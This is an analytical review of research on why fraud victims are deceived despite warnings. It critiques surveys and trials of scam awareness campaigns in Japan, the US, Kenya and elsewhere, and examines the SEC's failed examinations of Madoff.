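Most respondents were also confident that they could identify a fraud before it cost them money. On a five-point scale, 71% chose one of the top two points, as did 75% of investors and 79% of high earners. The confident respondents and those willing to invest add up to 134%, so at least 34% of all respondents must have been both. Among investors, the overlap must be at least 47%.

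Fontes and colleagues describe investors and high earners as overconfident, but the poll can't show whether confident people are more likely to become victims. Respondents who had lost money to fraud in the past year were much less confident than the rest (42% compared with 76%). However, losing money probably lowered their confidence, and the question about losses came just before the one about confidence, so this gap doesn't refute the overconfidence explanation.

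The figures on losses fit less well with the idea that knowledge makes people vulnerable. Overall, 14% said they had definitely or probably lost money to fraud in the past year. The share was 11% among college graduates and 22% among people without a high school diploma. It was 10% among people earning $100,000 or more and 19% among those earning under $50,000. High earners were more likely to accept the suspicious investment but about half as likely to report losing money. Less educated and poorer people also reported fewer suspicious messages, so more contact from fraudsters probably doesn't explain their higher rate of loss, unless they failed to recognise many of the messages as suspicious.

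Part of the answer may be that the poll asked about losses to any kind of fraud. Graduates and high earners could be good at avoiding the most common scams but still vulnerable to fraudulent investments. For instance, 23% of cryptocurrency owners had lost money, compared with 13% of other people. In the FINRA Foundation's 2012 survey, which asked about many investment offers, people with more education had lost money more often.

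The investment question may also be a poor test of whether people can detect fraud. Readers who take "guaranteed" and "risk-free" as facts about an imaginary investment can reasonably say yes, because a certain 25% a year would beat anything on the market. People with savings and investing experience would have the most reason to want it. Respondents couldn't answer "only after checking", and two thirds of those who said yes chose "probably", which could mean that. Fontes and colleagues still counted every yes as a failure to detect the warning signs, and concluded that nearly two thirds of people would probably lose money to such a scheme. The poll shows that many people find the offer attractive, but not how many would send money to a stranger who made it.

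## Why victims who had been warned still paid

Many people who lose money to a scam had heard of it beforehand. In a survey by Japan's National Police Agency, 70.7% of victims already knew of the method the fraudsters used, and 67.4% said they hadn't considered the possibility of a scam while it was happening. If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 38% of victims knew the method but didn't consider that possibility, which is more than half of those who knew. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, take both figures from the agency's 2009 white paper and infer that most victims had entirely forgotten the warnings. The figures don't quite show this, because some of the 67.4% may never have been warned.

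### The missing comparison

The share of victims who knew about a scam doesn't show on its own whether knowing about it protects people. Suppose fraudsters call 10,000 people and 245 lose money, of whom 170 (69%) knew about the scam. Those who knew were less likely to lose money only if they made up more than 69% of the 10,000 people called.

| Invented figures: share of the 10,000 who knew | Losses among those who knew | Losses among those who didn't |
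|---|---|---|
| 50% | 170 of 5,000 (3.4%) | 75 of 5,000 (1.5%) |
| 70% | 170 of 7,000 (2.4%) | 75 of 3,000 (2.5%) |
| 85% | 170 of 8,500 (2.0%) | 75 of 1,500 (5.0%) |

Daiku and colleagues don't report how many non-victims knew the trick, so each row uses the same victims but assumes a different share of people called who knew it. If half of the people called knew the trick, knowledge would seem to more than double the risk, but if 85% knew it, knowledge would seem to cut the risk by 60%.

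In 2018, Japan's police agency surveyed people who had received "It's me" calls, in which fraudsters pose as relatives. Kitamura (2023) reproduces the results in *なお続くオレオレ詐欺の巧妙さ*. Of 354 victims, 96.9% had known of this kind of fraud, as had 97.9% of 428 people who saw through the call themselves. The odds of losing money were about a third lower for people who knew of it, but only 11 victims and 9 non-victims hadn't, so the margin of error runs from roughly 70% lower to 60% higher. The survey therefore can't show how much this knowledge helps, but since nearly all the victims had heard of the scam, knowing about it clearly isn't enough.

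The groups differed more in their confidence. Most people in both groups had thought they would never be victims, but this belief was more common among those who lost money (78.2%, compared with 56.8%). Of the victims who had thought they were safe, 57% had trusted their ability to recognise a relative's voice or a lie, and 28% said they had known the tricks in detail. Some of them may have relied on that knowledge instead of taking precautions.

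### Having heard of a scam and knowing how it works

Newer police surveys suggest that many victims had heard of the general type of fraud but didn't know the particular trick used on them. In the Shiga police's *特殊詐欺の被害者アンケートから判明した被害防止のポイントについて* (2023), 100 of 104 victims had heard of "special fraud", the official term for frauds in which the fraudster wins the victim's trust without meeting them, usually by phone. Only 23 of those 100 knew the trick that had deceived them. The share can be much higher, as in the Aichi police's survey (2022), where 92.5% of "It's me" fraud victims and 65.2% of refund fraud victims had known the trick.

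The most recent survey, the Nagano police's *令和７年中の電話でお金詐欺（特殊詐欺）被害者に対するアンケート調査結果* (2026), covers 226 people who lost money in 2025. All of them had known of "It's me" fraud, but only 58% knew of false billing, 40% of refund fraud and 20% of a trick in which a visitor swaps the victim's bank card for another. When the police asked why they had believed the caller, 139 said they trusted his supposed profession, and only five said he sounded like a relative. Many victims may therefore have met a different scam from the one they all knew about.

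The name "It's me" fraud also covers more than people tend to assume. The official category includes callers who pose as police officers or lawyers, so someone who pictures a fake grandson might not think of it when a fake policeman rings. In the Aichi police's *自分が実際に被害に遭った手口について* (2023), victims who had known the trick explained why this hadn't helped. One had thought "It's me" fraud meant a fake son, so a call from a grandson had seemed genuine. Another had heard the term "refund fraud" but didn't know what it involved.

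Official warnings may also have left people unaware of the specific trick used on them. According to Kagoshima Prefecture, 89 of 106 victims there had received a warning about telephone fraud, yet 61 said they would have held back if they had known the trick.

This ambiguity also affects comparisons with the public. In the Kagawa police's 2019 survey of 250 residents, *特殊詐欺についてのアンケート*, 89.2% knew both the name of "It's me" fraud and how it works, and another 9.2% knew only the name. The share of Aichi victims who "knew", 92.5%, falls between 89.2% and the combined 98.4%. Without knowing what the victims meant, we cannot tell whether they were better or worse informed than other people, even ignoring the differences between the two prefectures.

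Awareness may help more when a trick is new and many people haven't heard of it. For the Aichi police's *心理学者による特殊詐欺被害者の特性分析結果(抜粋)* (2022), two psychologists compared 397 victims with 84 people who had seen through a fraud, and found that the victims were more often unaware of newer tricks. Titus and Gover report in *Personal Fraud* that, in an American survey from the 1990s, attempts were less likely to succeed if the target had heard of that type of fraud.

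A fraudster can sometimes use a victim's awareness of a scam to win her trust. Japan Post Bank's *オレオレ詐欺（振込型）の犯罪事例* describes a woman in her fifties who thought a caller posing as her son sounded wrong and questioned him. He told her this wasn't an "It's me" scam. She reasoned that a criminal would never mention the scam, and the next day she sent him 980,000 yen.

### A warning that people had to remember

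In the Yamanashi police's *アンケート結果* (2024), 80% of 65 victims said they had been well aware of telephone fraud, but 77% said it never occurred to them during the call that it might be fraud. Daiku and colleagues ran an experiment on why people fail to use what they know.

One explanation relies on a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who distinguish two routes by which people process a persuasive message. On the central route, people weigh what the message claims, which requires motivation and the ability to concentrate. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as who sent it. In most earlier experiments on forewarning, researchers told people that a persuasive message was coming, so they could prepare objections. Someone at home doesn't know when a fraudster will call, so they have to remember the warning and think of objections while the caller is talking.

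To imitate this, Daiku and colleagues hid a warning in a questionnaire that they presented as practice with the software. They analysed the answers of 162 people. Of these, 79 read that con artists exploit the "black background effect", a tendency the researchers had invented, in which people become gullible when reading white letters on black. The other 83 read about optimism bias instead. Everyone then spent 60 seconds with an advertisement for bottled water, printed in white on black. The researchers told some people to read it carefully and had others do sums at the same time, such as deciding whether 56 − 17 or 8 × 5 is larger.

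| Average score, from 1 to 7 | Careful, warned | Careful, not warned | Distracted, warned | Distracted, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the advertiser manipulative | 5.01 | 4.20 | 4.47 | 4.35 |
| Thought of the questionnaire while reading | 5.00 | 2.80 | 4.02 | 2.35 |
| Wanted to buy the water | 2.33 | 3.26 | 2.78 | 2.67 |

The warning raised suspicion by 0.81 points among careful readers. Among distracted readers the difference was only 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. Careful readers who had seen the warning were also less interested in buying the water.

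Afterwards, 96% of the warned participants recognised the term "black background effect" and 65% remembered it as something to beware of, but neither result was related to how suspicious they had been. Suspicion was related to whether they had thought of the questionnaire while looking at the advertisement (a correlation of 0.47). Similarly, a fraud victim may truthfully tell a police officer that he knew about a trick, even though it never came to mind during the phone call.

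Daiku and colleagues conclude that distraction stops people from remembering a warning, but their figures suggest that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. Distracted readers who had seen the warning thought of the questionnaire much more than those who hadn't (4.02 compared with 2.35), yet they were hardly more suspicious. They may have remembered the warning but lacked the attention to use it. The memory scores are a little doubtful, though, because participants gave them after the advertisement, when some may have guessed the purpose of the study.

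The paper's title claims more than the experiment can support. The warning's extra benefit for careful readers explained only about 2% of the variation in suspicion, and a small pilot study had found no significant effect. With roughly 40 people in each group, the experiment also can't rule out that the warning raised distracted readers' suspicion by as much as half a point.

A bottled-water advertisement is a poor model of a scam. Participants risked no money and faced no persistent caller, and arithmetic stood in for the fear and excitement that fraudsters arouse. White lettering also isn't evidence of dishonesty. The warning made careful readers more suspicious, but the experiment couldn't show whether it made them better at telling a dishonest seller from an honest one.

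### Warnings at the moment of payment

People also dismiss warnings that appear on the payment screen, where they don't have to rely on memory. For *Mental States*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 Chinese victims of online scams aged 18 to 25, all of whom had been to university. Nine of the 17 had seen a warning from the payment platform as they paid, and some of them responded in more than one way. Six skipped the warning. Five wondered why it had appeared, of whom four came up with their own innocent explanation and two asked the scammer. The victims said they took the warning for a general notice that wasn't aimed at them, or for a bug.

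Wen and colleagues argue that by this point the victims had already explained the situation to themselves as something other than a scam, so the warning seemed irrelevant. Their experience with earlier warnings may have encouraged this. On Alipay, a Chinese payment platform, about 95% of the standard warnings appeared on safe payments that users rightly completed, so a user who assumes such a warning is a false alarm will usually be correct. The team later tested redesigned warnings on Alipay, which reduced fraud.

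The interviews can't show how often payment warnings fail, because anyone who heeded one and kept their money wasn't eligible. Victims' reports about warnings from bank clerks have the same limitation. Maruyama, a National Police Agency official, writes in *オレオレ詐欺をはじめとする特殊詐欺の被害防止対策等について* (2019) that bank staff, shop workers and others prevented about 14,000 frauds in 2018 by questioning customers. Police recorded 17,844 cases that year. Maruyama also explains that fraudsters expect these questions and tell victims how to answer them. In another case from Japan Post Bank, a woman in her sixties wanted to send 4 million yen to a caller she believed was her son. The caller had told her to say she was paying for a car.

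Of the 226 Nagano victims, 200 had consulted nobody, although a relative or friend might have asked harder questions. Most of the 200 (138) said this was because they believed the caller, while 25 said he had told them not to consult anyone.

### Victims who noticed nothing wrong

In the Dutch survey of fraud in 2020, 77.9% of 393 victims said they hadn't noticed anything wrong, and 38% thought nobody could have prevented the fraud. Junger and colleagues contrast them with the near victims, most of whom credited their knowledge of fraud with helping them avoid it. They recommend that governments and companies do more to inform the public.

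But victims and near victims had mostly encountered different frauds. Phishing accounted for 322 of the 958 attempts that near victims described, and purchase scams for only 34. Of the 243 victims who thought someone could have prevented their loss, 140 had lost money in a purchase scam. A phishing email may contain a wrong address or clumsy wording, whereas a fraudulent online shop can look normal until the parcel doesn't arrive, so some victims may have had few warning signs to notice. Even among near victims, 84% of those who escaped phishing mentioned knowledge of fraud, compared with 41% of those who escaped a purchase scam.

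Junger and colleagues also looked at whether near victims had fallen victim to a separate fraud in the same year. Of those who had used some form of knowledge to detect the attempt they described, 15.3% had, compared with 35.6% of the rest. This suggests that useful knowledge carries over from one fraud to another, or that knowledgeable people are more careful in general.

About 27% of near victims who had relied on distrust or on checking the facts were also victims, a higher rate than among other people. The researchers left anyone who had also used knowledge out of these groups, so the groups were mostly people who knew less, and the higher rate doesn't mean that checking is dangerous. In the American survey that Titus and Gover describe, fraud attempts succeeded less often when the target tried to investigate before responding.

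### Losing money more than once

Of the Dutch victims, 40.2% had been defrauded more than once, even though the first fraud should have been a memorable warning. About 16% of the population was defrauded in 2020. If frauds were spread randomly across the population, only about 8% of victims would have been defrauded again in the same year.

Titus and Gover give two explanations for why people are defrauded more than once. One is that some people have lasting traits or habits that put them at risk every time, such as entering prize draws or failing to check offers. The other is that the first fraud makes the next more likely, because the victim's name ends up on one of the "mooch lists" that fraudsters trade.

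Lasting differences in people's risk of fraud could by themselves produce much repeat victimisation. Suppose that 10% of people have a 30% chance of losing money each year, that everyone else has a 2% chance, and that being defrauded does not change anyone's risk, for instance by putting their name on a list sold to other fraudsters. In the first year, 4.8% of people lose money, and most of these victims are in the high-risk group. In the second year, 19.5% of the first-year victims lose money again, almost five times the rate of about 4% among everyone else.

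Titus and Gover knew of no data that distinguished between the two explanations, and concluded that both probably contribute. Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025) found in *Who's at Risk and Why?* that, among 8,151 Chinese adults aged 57 and over, earlier experience of fraud was linked to contact with fraudsters, victimisation and the amount lost. Reselling victims' names would increase contact, but so would a habit of answering every call.

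A better test is to compare people whom fraudsters have already contacted, since being on a list mainly affects whether someone gets an offer. In the Scam Tracker survey, which made this comparison, people with earlier losses were still more likely to respond to a new offer. The resale of lists alone can't easily explain that, unless fraudsters make more persuasive offers to the people on them. Fraudsters do have one offer designed for past victims, a promise to recover stolen money, which appeals only to people who know they have lost some.

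## What controlled tests of warnings and training achieved

Most victims in the Japanese police survey already knew the trick. Daiku and colleagues describe this as inconsistent with experiments in which warnings worked, but both results can be true because a survey of victims leaves out everyone who avoided fraud because of a warning.

In those experiments, researchers chose at random who received a warning, so the warned and unwarned groups should have been alike in other ways. They compared how the groups responded to a fraud. But less interest in frauds doesn't prove better judgement, because someone who refuses every offer will avoid fraud and also turn away honest sellers and genuine calls from the bank. To find out whether a warning improves judgement, researchers also have to test people on honest offers, and in some of the best-known trials they didn't.

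### Warning people who had already lost money

Fraudsters trade the names of past victims, so these people need protection more than most. Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested whether a phone call could protect them. According to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024), the participants were 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers warned some of them about one type of scam and others about a different type, and asked a control group about television.

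Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer called with a mock scam. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, he told each person that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that his company would help with the application for $279. He asked only whether the person would accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number.

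Both warnings made people less likely to accept the package without reservation. Those warned about this scam more often refused outright, while those warned about a different scam more often accepted but voiced doubts. The warning about a different scam therefore still helped, but less strongly. Doubts might have stopped people from paying the invoice later, but the test ended before that point.

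Surprisingly, the warning about the same scam worked only in the two-week test, whereas the warning about a different scam still worked after four weeks. In the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), a committee of officials and researchers cites the trial as limited evidence that people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details. But a warning about the same scam also has a gist, so this doesn't fully explain the difference. Chance may also have played a part, because dividing people among three messages and two delays left only about 150 per group.

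The researchers made no honest calls, so the warned victims may simply have become warier of strangers on the phone. This hardly matters for people on fraudsters' lists, because they lose little by turning down every unsolicited offer of a grant.

AARP ran a smaller test in 2003 with people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call sheets. Volunteers reached 119 of them and gave each one either a warning or a control message about television. Within five days a caller made a fraudulent pitch, and those who had been warned were significantly less susceptible. The FTC committee notes that people who had made their own plan for ending a sales call responded less to the later pitch. Telling people to picture someone in a black ski mask at the door whenever a telemarketer phoned didn't help.

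The best evidence that warnings prevent actual fraud comes from a trial of mailed warnings. DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, randomly assigned the addresses of known older victims of mail fraud to three groups. One group received a letter in which the Postal Inspection Service told them that they had paid money in response to a mail scam and might receive more scams, and explained how to spot one. Another group received the same letter and five further mailings, two weeks apart, while the control group received nothing. The Inspection Service was intercepting mail that victims sent to fraudsters, so for four months the researchers could match the return addresses to their list.

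The single letter reduced the rate of revictimization by 8.6%, and the series reduced it by 22.4%. If these are proportional reductions and, for example, 20% of the control group responded to another scam, about 18.3% would have done so after one letter and 15.5% after the series. Most people who would have responded without a warning therefore still responded, even though a government agency had told them they had already paid a fraudster.

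DeLiema and colleagues counted victims from intercepted mail, whereas most researchers in this field rely on what people say they would do. However, their count leaves out victims who paid by phone or online, and those whose mail the Inspection Service missed. The extra mailings continued for about half of the four months, so part of the larger reduction may depend on reminders still arriving. The intercepted mail also can't show whether the recipients stopped answering honest appeals, such as those from charities.

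### A three-minute lesson about investment fraud

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2021; journal version 2022), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues tested a short online lesson on 1,976 members of a representative panel of US adults. A third watched a three-minute video, a third read the same content as text, and a third had no lesson. The lesson taught more about persuasion than finance, covering five tactics: promising enormous returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving something away so that the target feels obliged.

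Everyone then read three investment pitches, two adapted from real frauds and one copied from a large brokerage firm. Participants rated how likely they would be to invest if they had the money, from 1 (not at all likely) to 10 (extremely likely). Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson were due to get a reminder, in whichever form they hadn't seen before. After six months, 1,780 participants rated the original pitches and three new ones.

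| Average willingness to invest | Fraudulent pitches | Honest pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately: no lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Immediately: text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Immediately: video | 3.21 | 4.80 |
| Six months: no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months: text only | 5.6 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months: video only | 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months: lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Immediately after the lesson, interest in the frauds was about 40% lower than in the control group, while interest in the honest investment was only slightly lower. The control group liked the frauds a little better than the honest investment, but people who had just had a lesson clearly preferred the honest investment. They also put the chance of losing money in the frauds at about 55%, compared with 29% in the control group. For the honest investment, the figures were about 36% and 32%. The immediate effect of the lesson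 was therefore mostly to help people tell the frauds from the honest investment, though it also made them a little more suspicious in general. But this was an easy test, because the pitches used several of the tactics that participants had just read or heard about.

After six months, a single lesson had no detectable effect. People assigned to the reminder were still 0.55 points less interested in the frauds than the control group, after adjusting for their backgrounds. That is a reduction of about 10%, and roughly a quarter of the original effect. Their interest in honest investments was only 0.2 points lower than the control group's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results were similar for pitches that participants hadn't seen before, so what they had learned carried over to new investment frauds. Even so, people in the reminder group still found the frauds more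 attractive than the honest investments.

The FTC committee concludes that the benefits lasted at least three months "if, and only if" people received a reminder, but the experiment doesn't establish that the reminder was necessary. People who received it had seen a lesson three months before the final test, while the others hadn't seen one for six months. Nobody was tested three months after a single lesson, so its benefits might have lasted that long too. The researchers would have needed a group whose only lesson came three months before the final test to separate the effect of repeating the lesson from the effect of having seen it more recently.

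The reminder helped mainly people who already knew something about finance. Almost the entire effect that Burke and colleagues found came from people who scored in the top two thirds on a 14-question financial literacy quiz. In the bottom third, the effect was small and not statistically significant. The pattern was the same for cognitive ability. Among people with low cognitive ability, those who had only read the text went on to estimate the chance of losing money in the frauds as 5.9 percentage points lower than the control group did. The text may have misled them, but the researchers made many comparisons, so this result may be due to chance.

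The most financially literate participants benefited most, perhaps because they understood the lesson better. One might expect the opposite if financial knowledge made people easier to deceive. Burke and colleagues add that such people are also the most likely to invest, and so to encounter investment fraud. However, the researchers measured interest in a hypothetical purchase, with no seller on the phone to answer objections.

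### Catching more scams and rejecting more honest messages

Tips about phone scams had a less encouraging effect in Kenya. In an online survey for *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023), 1,000 people judged twelve text messages, of which eight were real scams and four were genuine messages from organisations such as banks and phone companies. After the first six messages, half of the participants read tips like those Kenyan companies give their customers, which warned of spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs or passwords. Everyone then judged the remaining six.

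In this second half, people without tips correctly identified 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. Tips raised the first figure by 8 points and lowered the second by 9. A standard measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a tendency to choose one of them, shows what happened:

d′ = z(share of scams called scams) − z(share of genuine messages called scams)

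Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. If someone becomes more suspicious of every message, they label more scams and more genuine messages as scams, and their d′ stays the same. People without tips labeled 69% of scams and 29% of genuine messages as scams, for a d′ of about 1.05. People with tips labeled 77% and 38% as scams, for a d′ of about 1.04. The tips made people more suspicious but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. The tips also raised people's confidence by 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

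Kubilay and colleagues used twice as many scams as genuine messages, which made the tips look more useful than they might be in ordinary life. Suppose someone receives 100 messages, 10 of them scams. At the rates in the experiment, the tips would lead this person to catch about one more scam but also to wrongly reject eight more genuine messages. That might still be worthwhile if the scam would have emptied a bank account and each mistake means only having to call the bank.

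The team had deliberately chosen ambiguous messages. On the easier ones, tips helped people identify scams without making them worse at recognising genuine messages. Of the four genuine messages, the tips made people worse at recognising only the two that contained one of the warning signs, such as a shortened link. Part of the problem was therefore that some honest companies' messages had features of scams. A lesson on persuasion tactics could have the same drawback, since honest salespeople also use urgency and testimonials.

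Tips seemed to work better for people with more than a secondary education and for those who used more digital financial services. This resembles the American result, in which people who already knew more gained more from the lesson. In an article about the Kenyan experiment, AMSE, the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, describes the American trials as similarly discouraging, with "null or weak effects that are mostly short-lived". That description fits the single investment lesson after six months, but it understates the lesson's immediate effect and the effect of the phone warning, which still worked after four weeks.

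Practice may teach people more than a list of warning signs. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a mobile game based on inoculation, the idea that people who meet a weakened form of manipulation and learn how it works will resist the real thing. Players make choices in simulated scams, and the game then explains the tactics, such as false authority or a small request that leads to larger ones. The researchers randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to about 15 minutes of this game, 10 minutes of awareness videos and safety tips, or 8 minutes of an unrelated game. Participants judged five scams and five genuine scenarios before and afterwards.

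ShieldUp! moderately improved people's ability to recognise scams compared with the unrelated game, while the videos and tips improved it less. Both also made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards. In a retest 21 days later, the extra suspicion had gone, but the ShieldUp! players were still better at recognising scams. If this result holds up, the game taught people to tell scams from genuine offers, and the general suspicion was a temporary side effect.

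These results call for caution, partly because Roy and colleagues planned to contact only the ShieldUp! and awareness groups after 21 days, which left no untreated group for comparison. Participants may have recognised more genuine scenarios simply because they were taking the test for the third time. The game and the test were also based on the same 31 victims' stories, so the scores don't show whether players could recognise an unfamiliar kind of scam. Finally, the researchers asked participants to look for scams, a prompt they wouldn't get from a real fraudster.

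Practice also helped in another trial. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 people took one of four online programmes about impostors. The only programme that worked had participants judge simulated scam emails.

### Null results and a simulation

Some warnings fail within two weeks, or even while people are looking at them. The FTC committee describes a small test in which Bullée and colleagues gave people a leaflet about technical support scams, where a caller pretends to fix the target's computer. Two weeks later, these people were no better at resisting a staged call than people who hadn't received the leaflet. Their ID holders also carried a warning, yet over half gave the caller a number from the back of their ID. In another experiment, a friendly researcher in a shopping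 area handed out a questionnaire asking for personal information. A warning at the top of every page told people never to share bank details, but it didn't significantly reduce the share who wrote down their account number. Forgetting can't explain this result, because the warning was in front of them.

A longer lesson doesn't necessarily work better. *Financial Frauds on Payment Cards* (Nicolini and Leonelli, 2021) compared 195 Italian finance students who attended a single seminar with 193 who didn't. Before and after the seminar, the students judged whether 20 scenarios were fraudulent or safe. The average number of correct answers rose from 12.9 to 13.5 among those who attended and from 12.8 to 13.2 among the others. Those who attended improved by 0.19 answers more (p = .58), with a margin of error from about half an answer worse to nearly one answer better. The total score would also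 hide an effect like the one in Kenya, where people judged scams more accurately but genuine messages less accurately, and the two changes cancelled out.

The students who knew more about finance and payment cards gave more correct answers. But when Nicolini and Leonelli deducted points for wrong answers, financial knowledge no longer clearly predicted the score. Students who knew more about payment cards also chose "do not know" less often, so some of their knowledge may have made them more willing to decide without making them more accurate.

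The Danish study by Jensen and colleagues tested a warning delivered in the way closest to how most people receive them. In September 2020 the bank Spar Nord sent its customers over 40 a message through its online banking portal. The message said criminals were posing as the bank, the police and other authorities, and told customers to hang up on anyone who asked for their personal details or login code. The researchers compared fraud among older and younger customers in the six months before and after the message, using 247 victims and a sample of 1,200 other customers. They found no significant effect on fraud, either in this comparison or in a separate one of customers close to 40.

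The message was relevant, since 149 of the 247 cases involved phone calls seeking login details. But customers may not have read it. An anti-fraud expert at the bank also thought it awkward for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from a bank. Someone who takes the bank's advice seriously may also take a fake bank employee seriously.

The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Chance could have hidden a reduction of nearly 40%, even if the victims had been spread evenly across the two age groups and two periods, which would give the most precise comparison. An effect as large as the 22.4% from the series of mailed letters would probably have gone undetected.

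Another possibility is that education targets the wrong weakness. *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility* (DeLiema and Sur, 2022) used repeated measurements from older people in the Rush Memory and Aging Project to estimate how their susceptibility to scams would change over seven years if their well-being, or their health and financial literacy, were 10%, 50% or 100% higher. In the simulations, raising well-being reduced susceptibility more than raising literacy did, and even a 10% rise had a significant effect. Both changes helped slightly more among people without a college education and those with household incomes below $30,000.

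However, no one in this study received any help. The simulation can predict a real programme's results only if well-being itself protects people. Poor health, for example, might both lower well-being and make people easier to deceive. The comparison also treats a 10% rise in well-being as equivalent to a 10% rise in literacy. A short course might raise literacy by that much, but giving someone a greater sense of purpose could be much harder.

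## Professional checkers who were deceived

Most surveys of fraud victims measured financial knowledge with a short quiz, which reveals little about trained people. Gatekeepers, whose job is to check claims before others rely on them, are a stricter test of whether expertise protects against deception. One of the best-documented cases is the fraud run by Bernard Madoff. He was a New York broker who also managed money for investors, and he reported steady profits for decades. In December 2008 he confessed that the investment business was a Ponzi scheme. Prosecutors estimated that more than 15,400 investors had lost $64.8 billion on paper (McElhaney, 2021, *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns*).

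The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, had looked into Madoff's investment business five times since 1992 without finding the fraud. Its inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why and gave his findings to the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009).

### What the SEC knew about Madoff

Kotz found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff and knew of two sceptical articles from 2001. The 1992 complaint was about a company that offered "100%" safe investments and turned out to place all its clients' money with Madoff. Harry Markopolos, a portfolio manager, submitted several versions of his complaint between 2000 and 2005. In the 2005 version, he listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

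Much of the suspicion concerned Madoff's stated strategy. He claimed to buy shares that together tracked a stock index, sell options that gave away any gains above a certain level, and buy options that covered losses below another. For example, if the limits were 2% either way and the options cost nothing overall, an investor would lose 2% in a month when the market fell 5% and gain 2% in a month when it rose 5%. The strategy smooths returns, but they should still rise and fall with the market. A hedge fund manager told the SEC in 2003 that Madoff's returns had shown no correlation with the market in over ten years.

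The amount of trading was suspicious too. Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004* describes e-mails in which staff at Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm that had money with Madoff through another fund, worried about him. In one e-mail, an employee explained that he couldn't be trading the options he claimed, because the exchanges handled too few of them and he could hardly have found anyone to take the other side of such large private trades. SEC examiners came across the e-mails in April 2004 and understood that they cast doubt on "whether Madoff is trading at all".

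### What the examiners asked, and whom

Two SEC offices then examined Madoff at the same time, unaware of each other until Madoff told one of the teams. Both looked mainly for front-running, the illegal practice of trading ahead of customers' orders to profit when those orders move the price. Front-running would have produced real profits from real trades, so the examiners were assuming that Madoff's trades existed.

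SEC examiners caught Bernard Madoff in contradictions and mostly just asked him to explain them. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), he first said that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". When he said he had stopped using options in January 2004, the examiners dropped the subject. Yet he had sent confirmations of options trades in 2005 to Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its investors' money to him. The examiners had a list of such clients but contacted none of them. One team seems to have worried about disrupting his business, and the other feared legal liability.

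In each investigation or examination, SEC staff also had a chance to consult records that Madoff didn't control:

| Date | Outside record | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Shares held at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a central depository for securities | Got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2003 | Trade data from NASD, the brokers' regulator | Drafted a request but never sent it |
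| 2005 | Trades through Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades for him | Learned that his account had no recent transactions, but didn't pursue it |
| 2006–07 | Options positions on a particular date, from NASD | Learned that he had none, but didn't pursue it |
| 2006–07 | Records of his supposed European trading partners | Drafted a request but never sent it |
| 2006–07 | His account at DTC | Got the account number from Madoff but never checked it with DTC |

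Barclays' reply left room for an innocent explanation because it mentioned that a British affiliate also dealt with Madoff. An SEC official assumed that he had traded through a foreign firm, but nobody asked the affiliate. Madoff expected the DTC account number to expose him. He later told Kotz's office, "I thought it was the end game, over" (quoted in Hedge Fund Law Blog, *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*). In November 2007, the SEC wrote to his lawyer that it had finished investigating him and would not recommend any action (SEC, 2007).

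Consultants working for the inspector general later made the comparison that the examiners hadn't, using 14 large companies whose shares Madoff claimed to hold for Fairfield Sentry on 26 January 2005. His paperwork showed 35,682,300 shares, while DTC's records showed 90,200 for his entire firm, about one four-hundredth as many. The consultants already knew they were looking at a fraud, which makes any discrepancy easier to interpret, but anyone would have had reason to question a gap this large.

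Lack of expertise was part of the problem. The examiners specialised in brokers, and SEC managers admitted that their colleagues who dealt with investment advisers would have known to check who held the assets. Before the enforcement staff questioned Madoff in May 2006, a NASD official who thought some of the options strategies were "over their heads" warned them that they weren't ready. The people Madoff deceived were therefore not the SEC's best qualified. However, even someone who doesn't understand options can see a problem if a trader who claims to use them turns out to have none.

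It is harder to tell how much Madoff's standing influenced the examiners. He had served on SEC advisory committees and industry boards, and an SEC official who had worked in the examination office later married his niece. Kotz found no evidence that this relationship, or pressure from senior officials, affected the work. But the enforcement staff almost immediately disbelieved Markopolos's 2005 complaint. Madoff's reputation may have contributed, as may their failure to understand the complaint's analysis.

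The SEC's standing helped Madoff. He told hesitant investors that the agency had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them, so its careless examinations left them worse off than no examination would have.

### Investors who stayed away

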